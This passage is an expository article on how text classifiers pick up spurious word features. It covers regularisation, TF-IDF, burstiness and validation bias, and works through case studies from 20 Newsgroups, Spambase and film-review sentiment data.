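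Under L1, a word's weight stays at exactly zero unless the loss gradient for that weight is larger than α in absolute value. When all weights are zero, the gradient's absolute value is half the difference in counts, which is 3 for the informative word and 2.5 for the chance word. With α at 2.75, the informative word gets a weight and the five-document chance word initially does not, although the gradients change as other words enter the model. Ng shows in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that the number of examples L1-penalised logistic regression needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. For methods unaffected by rotations of the feature space, such as L2-penalised logistic regression, Ng proves that in the worst case the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. L1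 can still keep irrelevant words, and lecture slides from the University of British Columbia list false positives among its drawbacks because it tends to select too many variables.

The L1 and L2 penalties also differ when words occur together. Suppose ten names appear in the same three documents. A weight of 1 on one name and weights of 0.1 on all ten give every training document the same score. The L2 penalty is ten times smaller for the second arrangement, while the L1 penalty is the same for both. A cluster of chance words can therefore gain a large combined weight more easily under L2.

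TF-IDF can undo the benefit of a strong L2 penalty. By Verma's formula, the five-document word has an idf of 2.92 in a sample of 40, and the 18-document word has 1.77. The idf increases the data's effect on the weight during training, then multiplies the weight when the classifier scores a document. Ignoring the rescaling for length, the chance word's contribution becomes proportional to 5 × 2.92² = 43 and each informative word's to 6 × 1.77² = 19, so the chance word again outweighs two informative words combined.

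Experiments nevertheless favour the idf factor for small samples. In *Simple Baseline Machine Learning Text Classifiers for Small Datasets*, Riekert, Riekert and Klein (2021) trained linear classifiers on subsets of seven public datasets, drawing 20 different training sets for each size and design. With 50 to 500 training texts, the design they recommend had a mean accuracy of 66.8% with idf and 63.7% without it. The largest gain, from 29.7% to 39.1%, was in sorting questions into ten topics, where rare words are often good clues. By 10,000 texts, the average effect of idf across all designs had turned slightly negative. Idf magnifies useful rare words as well as chance ones, and the constructed sample is a hard case for TF-IDF because its only informative words are common.

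### One repetitive document

So far, each word has counted at most once per document. With raw counts, a single document can give a chance word a large weight. Suppose a surname occurs ten times in one A document and nowhere else. If the two classes contain the same number of words, naive Bayes gives the surname a weight of ln 11 = 2.40, compared with 0.69 when it counts documents. That is enough to outweigh three informative words, and a new document that uses the surname five times adds the weight five times.

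Such repetition is normal. *Modeling Word Burstiness Using the Dirichlet Distribution*, by Madsen, Kauchak and Elkan, describes how a word that has appeared once in a document is more likely to appear again. Naive Bayes on raw counts assumes instead that each position in a document is an independent draw. Under that assumption, the probability that a word with an overall rate of one in 1,000 occurs ten times in a 200-word document is about 2 in 100 trillion. Naive Bayes therefore treats ten mentions as ten separate pieces of evidence, when all ten may appear because one article was about one person.

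*Common TF-IDF Variants Arise as Key Components in the Test Statistic* (Ahmed, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026) compares this assumption with a beta-binomial model, in which each document draws its own rate for the word from a beta distribution and then draws its words at that rate. A precision parameter controls how much the rates differ between documents. When it is high, the model approaches independent draws, and when it is low, the word is absent from most documents and frequent in a few. Two variants of TF-IDF appear in the statistic that compares the models, so TF-IDF can be read partly as a measure of this burstiness. A bursty word is often a good clue to its document's topic, but it is weak evidence about the class when it is frequent in only one or two documents in the sample.

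The simplest remedy is to record only whether a word is present. Riekert and colleagues found that this raised average accuracy, most clearly with small training sets, though it lowered accuracy on two of the topic datasets. Verma's compromise, 1 + ln(count), turns ten occurrences into 3.3.

### When a fitted model prefers the wrong feature

Chance words can also help a dataset artefact outweigh the real signal. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) study models with more than enough adjustable weights to fit their training data perfectly. A bag-of-words model trained on 40 documents is usually one of these. The data in the study have a core feature, which reflects the label itself, and a spurious feature, which agrees with the label in most training examples but not all.

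When unpenalised logistic regression is trained on separable data, its weights grow without limit, but their proportions approach those of the max-margin classifier. That classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Sagawa and colleagues show that this favours solutions that memorise few examples. A model memorises an example when it fits the label using features that hardly affect any other example. In text, rare words can be such features.

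If a publisher's name appears in 19 of the 20 A documents and in one B document, a classifier that relies on the name has to memorise only two exceptions. If it relies instead on an informative word that is missing from eight A documents and present in six B documents, it has to memorise 14, so relying on the name takes much less weight overall.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for normally distributed features. When the minority is tiny and the core feature is noisy, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of the group it does worst on, whereas a model that cannot memorise can keep that error below a quarter. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, 10% of them in the minority, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5% and very large models had about 55%, even though the large models were better on average. This harm disappeared when the groups were equal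 in size. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare, the smallest network that learned to recognise blond hair had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks that fitted the training data perfectly had worst-group errors above 60%.

Discarding most of the majority examples solved this. A large network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA training data, balanced between the groups, had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Giving minority examples more weight in training did not solve it, because the max-margin classifier is the same whatever the weights. In the publisher example, discarding majority documents to balance the groups would leave four documents, and someone would first have to notice the name.

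In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) examine how the L2 penalty affects a model's reliance on a spurious feature. They measure this reliance by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and checking whether the output still varies with the original label. Without the penalty, linear regression barely relies on the spurious feature when examples greatly outnumber features, because the spurious feature adds nothing once the core feature is known.

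A penalty changes this. Take a label equal to a core feature, and a spurious feature that has a correlation of 0.8 with it, both with variance 1. With unlimited data and an L2 penalty of strength λ, regression gives these weights:

| λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 1 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Spurious feature | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Splitting weight between two correlated features lowers the sum of squared weights, so as the penalty increases, the spurious feature gains weight until the penalty is strong enough to shrink all the weights. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, under certain conditions, the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where reliance on the spurious feature is still rising. Tuning the penalty by held-out performance will therefore leave the model partly reliant on that feature, because it helps on data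 from the same source.

Removing the L2 penalty would not fix a 40-document classifier. Bombari and Mondelli also show that a model with far more weights than examples behaves like linear regression with an additional L2 penalty, even when trained without one. Their proofs and experiments, like those of Sagawa and colleagues, concern images and artificial data, so they explain a mechanism but do not predict the size of the effect in text. The mechanism suggests that an L2 penalty chosen to suppress chance words may leave artefacts in place or strengthen them.

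### Frequency limits and smoothing

The chance word that occurs in five documents survives a minimum document frequency of five. In Davis's idealised vocabulary, raising the minimum to six cuts the expected number of words that appear in only one class by chance from about 16 to about five, and raising it to eight leaves such a word only about half the time. But a minimum of eight also keeps only 900 of the 7,200 words and discards any informative word that occurs in seven or fewer documents.

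In *Fightin' Words*, a study of how to find the words that distinguish political groups, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) argue that a frequency cut-off generally removes the worst cases without solving the problem. Their example is a published list of baby names that best signal highly educated parents, which excluded names used fewer than ten times. Monroe and colleagues suspect that the names at the top occurred barely more than ten times. With any cut-off, the most extreme ratios belong to the rarest words that pass. In the 40-document sample, a minimum count of eight leaves far fewer one-class words, but they have larger weights, at least ln 9 = 2.20 each.

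Stronger smoothing affects the weights of all words at once. If naive Bayes adds 3 to each count instead of 1, the chance word gets ln (8/3) = 0.98 and two informative words together get 2 × ln (15/9) = 1.02, just enough to outweigh it. For a single informative word to outweigh the chance word, naive Bayes has to add more than 30 to each count, which is more than the number of real documents in a class. As the added number grows, weights become proportional to the difference in counts, as they do under a strong L2 penalty, and common chance words gain the same advantage.

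### "Fightin' Words" and the uncertainty of a weight

Monroe and colleagues tested several measures for finding the words that separate Democrats from Republicans, using US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's put *to* at the top for Democrats and *the* for Republicans. Ratios favored rare words instead. The odds of using *April* were 7.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, compared with 5.4 times for variants of *baby*. Words used by only one party, such as *bankruptcy* for the Democrats and *Chinese* for the Republicans, had infinite ratios. Adding 0.5 to the counts still left obscure words at the top.

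Deleting stop words would have been a poor fix, because it would have removed *her*, which almost certainly has political content in a debate on abortion, and kept *Senate*, which ranked high only because it was common.

The solution they recommend for ranking words has two parts. One is a prior, a set of imaginary counts that represents how often each word occurs in Senate speech generally. If a word occurs y times among a party's n words, and its prior count is a out of a total of a₀, the difference between parties D and R is

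δ = ln [ (y_D + a) / (n_D + a₀ − y_D − a) ] − ln [ (y_R + a) / (n_R + a₀ − y_R − a) ]

Common words get large prior counts and rare words small ones, whereas ordinary smoothing adds the same number to each. The other part is to divide δ by its standard error:

z = δ / √variance, where variance ≈ 1/(y_D + a) + 1/(y_R + a)

A rare word has a small count in at least one denominator of the variance formula, so its variance is large and its z-score is modest. Dividing by the standard error moved *women*, *right* and *baby* up the ranking. Adding the prior then replaced *the*, *of* and *not* in the Republican list with words such as *infant* and *brutal*.

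For the 40-document sample, the variance needs two more terms because the informative words are so common. With a prior worth 20 documents per class, the informative word has a z of 1.34 and the chance word 1.62. The chance word still ranks higher, but both are below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, so a cautious analyst would select neither. With 4,000 documents, the informative word has a z of 18.7 and the chance word 1.1. The method cannot find a signal that the sample is too small to show, but it does keep analysts from mistaking large weights for strong evidence.

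Monroe and colleagues also tried a Laplace prior, equivalent to an L1 penalty. They checked it on speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where they expected no party difference, and found only a handful of words with very small effects, among them *football* as slightly Republican. They judge the word lists mainly by whether they make political sense, which is a weaker test than prediction. That test can also mislead. For example, *bankruptcy* had a real connection with the debate because a Democratic senator had proposed an amendment to stop protesters at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to avoid fines.

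### Resampling and learning curves

Another way to find unreliable words is to refit the classifier on different parts of the sample and see which words keep their rank. Fu and Fu-Liu (2005), in *Evaluation of gene importance in microarray data based upon probability of selection*, repeatedly select genes using different combinations of samples, then calculate a p-value for each gene from the results.

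However, resampling can make one-class words look more reliable than they are. If we repeatedly draw 20 documents from A and 20 from B with replacement, the chance word is missing from 0.3% of the resamples and favours A in all the others, because no B document in the sample contains it. The informative word favours B in about 1.5% of the resamples, so by this standard the chance word has the more reliable sign. Resampling does expose words that a selection procedure picked by a narrow margin over similar ones, but it cannot supply the B documents that the original sample missed.

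A learning curve, which plots held-out accuracy against the number of training documents, shows whether adding documents still improves the weights. For film reviews, Riekert and colleagues measured a mean accuracy of 65.5% with 50 training texts, 79.3% with 300, 83.9% with 1,000 and 89.6% with 10,000. They conclude that 300 labelled texts are often enough, but that depends on the accuracy needed. Between 300 and 10,000 texts, the error rate for film reviews halves, and accuracy in sorting questions into ten topics rises from 43.2% to 66.7%.

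With 300 training texts, the standard deviation of accuracy on the film reviews was only 0.85 percentage points across training sets. Accuracy doesn't directly show which words a classifier relies on, because two classifiers can be equally accurate with different chance words in them. A flat learning curve doesn't rule out artefacts either, because a classifier may have learned them from the first few hundred texts.

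### Choosing words inside each fold

In the simulation Simon describes, cross-validation failed to expose chance features when the held-out cases had helped to select them. Suppose an analyst picks the five-document chance word after looking at all 40 documents, then holds out one of the five that contain it. The word occurs in four of the remaining A documents and no B document, so it has a weight of ln 5 = 1.61 and correctly points to A. It will also be correct for each of the other four, because the analyst picked it for occurring only in A documents. If the analyst instead chooses words afresh from the 39 remaining documents, a chance word found in four A documents is about as likely to turn up in a held-out B document as in an A document.

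Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, measured how much difference this makes. One of their datasets covered 2,000 genes in 62 colon tissue samples, 40 of them tumours. They shuffled the labels 20 times and each time selected genes for a linear classifier by repeatedly discarding those with the smallest weights. When the selection used all the samples, leave-one-out cross-validation gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, the estimated error was between 40% and 45%, compared with 46% for guessing in proportion to the class sizes.

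With the true labels, the distortion was smaller but still large enough to mislead. For three genes chosen by a different method, the uncorrected error was 6.5% on the colon samples and zero on a set of 72 leukaemia samples, in agreement with results other researchers had published. The corrected estimates were about 15% for the colon samples and 5% for the leukaemia samples.

The correction has to cover every step that uses the labels, including any ranking of words by class. Ambroise and McLachlan recommend ten folds over leave-one-out, whose estimates vary more. They warn that the genes selected in each fold will generally include only a few from the original set, so the procedure estimates the error of the selection method and does not validate any particular list. For small samples, they also suggest a bootstrap estimate that combines the error on the training data with the error on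 samples left out of each resample. It gives more weight to the left-out error when the classifier overfits.

Gene selection did little to improve accuracy. The corrected error stayed almost constant until the procedure had cut the set to about 64 genes, then rose sharply.

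## Newsgroups and spam: header words and the owner's name

Words that predicted the label by chance in the 40-document sample would lose their influence in a larger one. Two older collections, each with thousands of messages, contain misleading words that would still look predictive with more data of the same kind. In 20 Newsgroups, these are mostly fragments of message headers and the names of frequent posters. In Spambase, they include the first name of the man who donated the data.

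### Atheism, Christianity and the word "Posting"

The 20 Newsgroups dataset holds about 18,000 messages from 20 internet discussion groups, on subjects such as hockey, cryptography and religion. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a support vector machine to tell messages in the atheism group from those in the Christianity group by their words. It labelled 94% of held-out messages correctly. The model used an RBF kernel, so it scored each new message by its similarity to certain training messages and had no list of word weights. They therefore used LIME, their method for estimating which words most influenced a single prediction.

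For one message, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The first two come from a header line, NNTP-Posting-Host, which identifies the computer that sent the message, and "Re" marks a reply. None of them is related to religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

If the two groups were the same size, a program that answered "atheism" whenever it found "Posting" and "Christianity" otherwise would be right about 72% of the time. The classifier needs other words to reach 94%, but those words need not be more relevant to the topic. Ribeiro and colleagues found that even without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of prolific posters.

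*LIME*, a 2016 blog post about the method, describes the same problem in a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 500. Its test accuracy was 92.4%. "Posting" occurred in 21.6% of the training messages but only twice in the Christianity group. The test set had almost the same pattern, with the word in almost 20% of messages and again only twice in the Christianity group, so the pattern is an artefact of the dataset and not due to chance.

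### How LIME works

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It treats the classifier as a black box and watches how the output changes as words disappear from one document. It makes thousands of copies of the document, deletes a random selection of words from each, and records the classifier's probability for every copy. It then fits a short linear formula to those probabilities, choosing the word weights w that minimise

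Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − w·z ]²

Here z is a list of ones and zeros showing which words a copy still contains, f(z) is the classifier's probability for that copy, and w·z is the sum of the weights of the remaining words. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original, gives closer copies more influence, and σ sets how quickly that influence fades with distance. To keep the explanation readable, LIME first picks a handful of words using an L1 penalty, then fits their weights without the penalty.

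The blog post uses the sentence "I hate this movie" as its example. LIME would test versions with words removed, such as "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie". If the probability changes only when "hate" is missing, LIME gives "hate" nearly all the weight.

Deleting one word at a time, though simpler, fails when words can stand in for each other. For example, a classifier might give atheism a probability of 0.9 if a message contains "Posting" or "Host" or both, and 0.3 if it contains neither. Deleting either word from a message that has both changes nothing, so each seems irrelevant. If we instead try all four combinations and fit a linear formula with a constant, counting each combination equally, both words get a weight of 0.3. The formula is an approximation, and for a message with neither word it predicts 0.45 instead of the classifier's 0.3.

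Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers whose workings they knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regression on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words, then counted how many of those words the explanations recovered. LIME recovered over 90% on average. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

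In the blog post's example, the random forest gives a message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME attributes 0.14 of this to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP". Deleting both words lowers the probability to about 0.31, so the prediction switches to Christianity even though the body of the message is unchanged.

A person can learn little about the classifier as a whole from the explanation of one message, and has time to read only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore give each word an overall importance, the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across many explanations. They then choose messages one at a time, always taking the one whose explanation adds the most important words not yet covered, as measured by their total importance. Explanations of randomly selected messages are more likely to repeat the same few words.

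### Letting non-experts delete words

To measure how the classifier would do on other text, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. They tested the original support vector machine and a second one, trained after they had removed many of the unhelpful words by hand:

| | Newsgroup test messages | Religion web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
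| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the original classifier, which does only a little better than guessing on web pages. The gap of 12 percentage points between the two classifiers on web pages is a better guide to the harm done by header words and names than the original's 37-point drop, because the cleaned classifier also loses almost 20 points. That loss is partly because web pages are a different kind of writing from newsgroup messages, and perhaps partly because some misleading words remained.

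Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The participants had basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side, for up to six messages and with up to six words per message. Most chose the better classifier, whichever method had produced the explanations.

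In a second experiment, the workers chose which words to remove themselves, starting from the original classifier. Ten people each saw explanations of ten messages, with ten words per message, and marked the words they thought the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained, which gave ten new classifiers. Five new people then cleaned each of these in the same way, and five more cleaned each of the results, which gave 50 classifiers in the second round and 250 in the third. Accuracy on the religion pages improved, although the workers did not know about those pages. It improved more when the selection procedure chose the messages than when they were chosen at random.

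Using that procedure, the workers removed about 200 words to reach each final classifier, which took just under 11 minutes. At least half of the workers selected 174 of those words, and all of them selected 68. "Posting" was therefore one of many words that looked out of place. The agreement is encouraging, but header fragments and surnames are easy to reject in a task about religion, and people might agree less about subtler words.

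### Before and after stripping

The makers of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, distribute 20 Newsgroups with an option to remove headers, signatures ("footers") and quotations from earlier messages. scikit-learn's *Real world datasets* tests the effect on naive Bayes with four groups: atheism, miscellaneous religion, computer graphics and space. The score is F1, averaged over the four groups:

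| Training messages | Test messages | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 0.882 |
| Complete | Stripped | 0.773 |
| Stripped | Stripped | 0.770 |

Retraining on stripped messages did not recover any of the loss. Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight almost separately, so retraining without the header words probably changed the weights of topic words very little. Logistic regression fits all its weights together, so it could behave differently.

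Part of the 0.11 drop occurs because stripping removes real evidence of the topic along with the names and addresses. The header includes the subject line, which in one atheism message mentions both morality and "Political Atheists". Quotations also contain what an earlier writer said about the topic. The documentation still recommends stripping, on the grounds that the lower score is more realistic. Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, offers a copy of the collection with headers, footers and quotations already removed.

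A linear model makes the change easy to see. scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* trains a linear classifier with an L2 penalty on the same four groups, using TF-IDF. It ranks words by weight times average TF-IDF value, so that a word has to be both influential and common to come out on top. These are the five highest for each group:

| | Complete messages | Stripped messages |
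|---|---|---|
| Atheism | keith, god, atheists, people, caltech | don, people, say, religion, post |
| Graphics | graphics, university, thanks, does, image | graphics, file, thanks, image, does |
| Space | space, nasa, orbit, moon, access | space, like, nasa, orbit, launch |
| Miscellaneous religion | christian, com, god, morality, people | god, christian, jesus, christians, wrong |

The word most strongly associated with the atheism class is "keith", the first name of Keith Allan Schneider, who posted from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Replies to him automatically quoted his name and address. The documentation's example is a message by Jon Livesey that contains "keith" and "caltech" only because Livesey was answering Schneider. One active participant's name can therefore end up in many other people's messages. The classifier dropped common English words and any word found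 in fewer than five messages, but neither filter removes a name that occurs this often.

Boyd-Graber's lecture slides, *Interpretability*, combine the two problems in an invented message. Someone called Keith Richards writes that Christianity is the one true religion, under a header that names the posting host. The slides point to two features, found in 21% and 11% of the training messages, that appear always or almost always in messages labelled atheism.

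Stripping shrinks the vocabulary from 7,831 words to 5,316 and removes "keith" and "caltech" from the top five. Their replacements are not obviously better. "Don" is probably what the software leaves of "don't", and "say" and "post" reflect how people argued in that group more than they reflect atheism. On the stripped messages, eight classifiers reached accuracies between 70.0% and 77.9%. The documentation describes the filtering as far from perfect.

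### George's mail

Spambase dates from 1999 and covers 4,601 email messages, each labelled as spam or legitimate. It replaces the text of each message with 57 numbers: the frequencies of 48 chosen words and six characters, and three measures of how much of the message is in capitals. With so few features and so many messages, there is little risk that a classifier will rely on a word that matches the label only by chance.

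The problem comes from the sources of the messages. According to the dataset's official description, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999), the spam came from a postmaster and from individuals who had filed it, while the legitimate mail came from filed work and personal messages, so the word "george" and the area code "650" indicate legitimate mail. Draper (2019), in *spam data context*, reproduces the part of the original documentation that explains why: the four creators worked at Hewlett-Packard Labs in Palo Alto, California, and the donor was George Forman, whose telephone number began with 650.

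Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook, use Spambase as a running example. They give the average percentage of a message's words that each word accounts for:

| | george | hp | hpl | edu | you | free | remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.26 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Legitimate mail | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 1.27 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

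In the legitimate mail, "george" is as common as "you".

The main model for these data is a generalised additive model, which works like logistic regression except that each feature contributes through a fitted curve instead of a single weight times a count. Trained on 3,065 messages, it misclassified about 5.5% of the other 1,536, compared with 7.6% for ordinary logistic regression. The straight-line part of each curve serves as a weight, with positive values pointing to spam. "George" has a weight of −5.0, by far the largest in size, followed by the dollar sign (+1.4), "hp" (−1.4), "edu" (−1.2) and "remove" (+0.9). The curve for "george" drops steeply as soon as the word appears and then levels off, so a single mention produces most of the word's effect.

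Hastie and colleagues also fitted a decision tree, which had an error rate of 9.3%. It treats frequent dollar signs as a sign of spam, but classifies the message as legitimate if "hp" is also frequent. All 22 test messages with both were legitimate, and were probably company business.

### One person's filter and everyone's

These rules make sense for George Forman, because mail that addresses him by name or discusses his employer is more likely to be mail he wants. Hastie and colleagues say the idea was to customise the word list for individual users.

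The same rules do harm in anyone else's inbox. In their introduction, Hastie and colleagues give an example of a simple rule that a learning method might use:

spam if 0.2 × (% you) − 0.3 × (% george) > 0

With the averages in the table, legitimate mail scores 0.2 × 1.27 − 0.3 × 1.27 = −0.13 and spam scores 0.2 × 2.26 = +0.45, so the rule classifies both correctly. Suppose another user, Maria, receives legitimate mail that uses "you" just as often but never mentions George. That mail scores 0.2 × 1.27 = +0.25, so the rule marks it as spam, as it would any message to her that contains "you". The fitted models use many more features and would fail less severely, but they would still tend to mark legitimate mail as spam, because they use "george" and "hp" only as evidence that mail is legitimate. The dataset's description calls such false positives very undesirable.

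A random test split cannot reveal this problem, but the high test score is not misleading if only George uses the filter. Whether "george" is a shortcut therefore depends on where the model will be used, which cannot be determined from the model or the data. Even for George, the filter would not stay accurate indefinitely. If he changed jobs, "hp" would become much less useful, and a spammer who learned his name could include it in messages. In the additive model, "1999", the year the data were collected, also indicates legitimate mail, with a weight of −0.7, but it presumably became useless soon afterwards.

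Researchers who train on 20 Newsgroups almost always use the name of the group as a stand-in for the topic of the message, and the header is worthless for recognising topics. Relying on "Posting" could be defended in a similar way only if the program's purpose were to sort new messages into the same two newsgroups, and only for as long as the groups' headers kept differing.

For a general spam filter, the Spambase description suggests either hiding such words from the classifier, as the crowd workers did with the newsgroup messages, or collecting legitimate mail from a very wide range of people. Mail from thousands of recipients would make George's name rare, so it would have little influence. The wider collection would also deal with words nobody had thought to hide.

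### What the weights leave out

Seeing which features a model uses can change whether people trust it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations of the predictions, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

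A word can, however, be a strong clue and still have almost no weight. "Hpl", short for Hewlett-Packard Labs, is 43 times as common in George's legitimate mail as in spam, yet its weight in the additive model is +0.05, which if anything points to spam. The model adjusts each word's effect for all the others, and "hp" and "george" already provide most of the information in "hpl". Someone who deleted only the words with large weights would leave "hpl" in, and the retrained model could use it as a partial substitute for the deleted words.

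This also makes it hard to judge a word's importance by deleting it. When Hastie and colleagues removed "george", the most heavily weighted feature, the AUC fell by less than 0.01 from 0.98. George could still influence the model's predictions, because "hp" and other traces of his work remained. Hastie and colleagues suggest looking at how individual predictions change, since AUC may change little even when a feature matters a good deal.

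Which words look informative also depends on how they are ranked. An older edition of scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* lists "sgi", "livesey", "caltech" and "keith" among the ten most informative words for atheism. The newer edition reports the same F1 score for the same naive Bayes set-up, but its list is "edu it and in you that is of to the". Words like these rank highest when the ranking uses only each word's frequency within one class and ignores the other classes. The newer edition still describes its list as showing names and addresses.

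Even a good ranking only shows which words the model uses, and somebody still has to decide which of them it should use. Later researchers have tried to automate that decision or have deleted the top-weighted words in bulk. Some words are hard to judge even by hand. "Thanks" is among the five strongest words for computer graphics both before and after stripping, probably because people went to that group to ask for help. The word is part of the message itself, so a header filter won't remove it, and it wouldn't help the model recognise a magazine article about graphics.

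## Film reviews: Spielberg as a positive word

A director's name in a film review, like "thanks" in a newsgroup message, is part of the text itself. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a bag-of-words logistic regression on 10,662 sentences from film reviews, half of them positive. Some words with large weights express opinions, such as *enjoyable*, *masterpiece*, *boring* and *failure*, but *Spielberg* and *animated* also had large positive weights. *Seagal*, the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, had a more negative weight than *failure*.

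Many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews, so the association between his name and positive reviews probably reflects a real tendency, and more reviews of the same films would not remove it. But the association may not hold for future films. If he makes a bad one, the classifier could label its reviews positive because they mention him.

### Would the label change if the word did?

Wang and Culotta call a word's correlation with the label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. The test is to imagine another word in its place and ask how likely the label is to change. *Spielberg* helps to predict the label but fails this test, because a favourable sentence about his directing would be just as favourable if it named another director.

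Two annotators who applied this standard to individual words agreed on 96% of them. The standard is still coarse, because a word can be praise in one sentence and criticism in another. For example, *joke* is positive in a review that says a comedian tells good jokes but negative in one that says a film "is a joke." Some researchers reject the distinction and count even *amazing* as a spurious cue.

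Rewriting thousands of sentences to test each word would take too long, so Wang and Culotta look for existing sentences that contain the word and similar ones that don't. They borrow this method, called matching, from studies of medical and social treatments, which compare each treated person with a similar untreated one. In their version, the treatment is the presence of the word.

For each sentence s that contains the word w, the procedure keeps up to five words on either side of w and deletes w itself. BERT converts this context into a list of numbers, so that similar contexts get similar lists. The procedure does the same with sentences that do not contain w, deleting a different word from each, and selects the sentence s* whose context is closest. The average treatment effect compares the labels, which are +1 for positive and −1 for negative:

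τ(w) = (1/N) Σ [ y(s) − y(s*) ]

N is the number of sentences that contain w, and y is a sentence's label, which is 1 for positive and −1 for negative. For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, matches "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. This pair contributes 1 − (−1) = 2 to the sum for *refreshing*. "Smoothly under the direction of Spielberg" matches "it works under the direction of Kevin". Both sentences are positive, so this pair contributes 0 to the sum for *Spielberg*.

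One pair is weak evidence, because the label applies to the whole sentence and the match covers only part of it. "It's rare to see a movie that" could just as easily begin a compliment. Averaging over many pairs helps only if the matches are good. Suppose *Spielberg* occurs in 20 positive sentences and 4 negative ones, and the matches are no better than random. The labels of the matched sentences then average about zero, and the estimated effect is (20 − 4)/24 = 0.67, which is the same correlation that matching was supposed to help explain.

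### A classifier for words

Wang and Culotta found that genuine and spurious words could have very similar estimated effects but differed in the quality of their matches. They therefore trained a second classifier, which labels words instead of sentences. Its features include the average effect, the effect in the five closest matches, several measures of how close the matches are, and the word's weight in the original model. It learns from words that the annotators marked as spurious or genuine.

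They tested it on film reviews, reviews of Kindle e-books, and two collections for detecting toxic language. The AUC here measures how well the classifier separates spurious words from genuine ones:

| | Labelled words | AUC, trained on the same collection | AUC, trained on the related collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 264 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews | 219 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 113 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
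| Toxic tweets | 117 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are respectable for a difficult set of words, all of which had large weights in the original models. A word classifier trained on one collection also works reasonably well on a related one, which saves labelling a new list. But it makes many mistakes. For example, the version trained on Kindle reviews ranked *intelligent* among the five film-review words most likely to be spurious, although the word is usually praise. Wang and Culotta attribute many of the errors to small samples, because some genuine words occur too rarely to have good matches.

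The method also needs people to label words. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) try to avoid this in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* by comparing which words a neural language model treats as similar before and after training. As a test, they selected Amazon reviews so that every review containing *movie* was negative. Before training, the nearest neighbours of *movie* included *film* and *music*, and afterwards they included *flawed* and *disappointing*. Such a large change suggests that the model has started to treat a neutral word as an opinion. The test used an artificially perfect correlation, so natural cases may be harder to detect.

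### What deletion gains and loses

Wang and Culotta then deleted words from the original classifier's vocabulary, starting with those most likely to be spurious. They measured the effect on two groups of test sentences. The minority group contains sentences in which a spurious word points to the wrong label, such as negative sentences that mention Spielberg or positive ones that mention Seagal. In the majority group, the same words point to the right label.

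Deletion raised AUC for the minority group by up to 0.20 on film reviews and 0.30 on Kindle reviews, but lowered it for the majority group by about 0.20 on both. On the toxicity data, accuracy in the minority group rose by up to 20 percentage points for comments and 30 for tweets.

Deleting these words is almost certain to bring some improvement in the minority group, because that group consists of sentences in which the words mislead. The comparison with random deletion is more informative. On film reviews, deleting words in the word classifier's order did much better than deleting them in a random order. Keeping only words from a published list of about 7,800 opinion words did worse than deletion, partly because general lists omit specialised complaints such as *typo* in a book review.

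When Wang and Culotta combined the two groups, performance gradually fell as they deleted more words. The majority group was larger, so its losses outweighed the minority's gains. Suppose deletion raises accuracy by 20 points on the 4 negative Spielberg sentences and lowers it by 20 points on the 20 positive ones. The overall change is

20 × (4/24) − 20 × (20/24) = −13.3 points

If Spielberg's next film is bad enough to reverse the proportions of positive and negative reviews that mention him, deleting the word "Spielberg" raises accuracy by 13.3 points. When the effects are equal in size, deletion raises average accuracy only if the word misleads the classifier more often than it helps. A random test split has the old proportions, so it would not show this gain. Someone who cares about the worst-served group may still delete the word and accept a lower average.

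### Editing a review until its label flips

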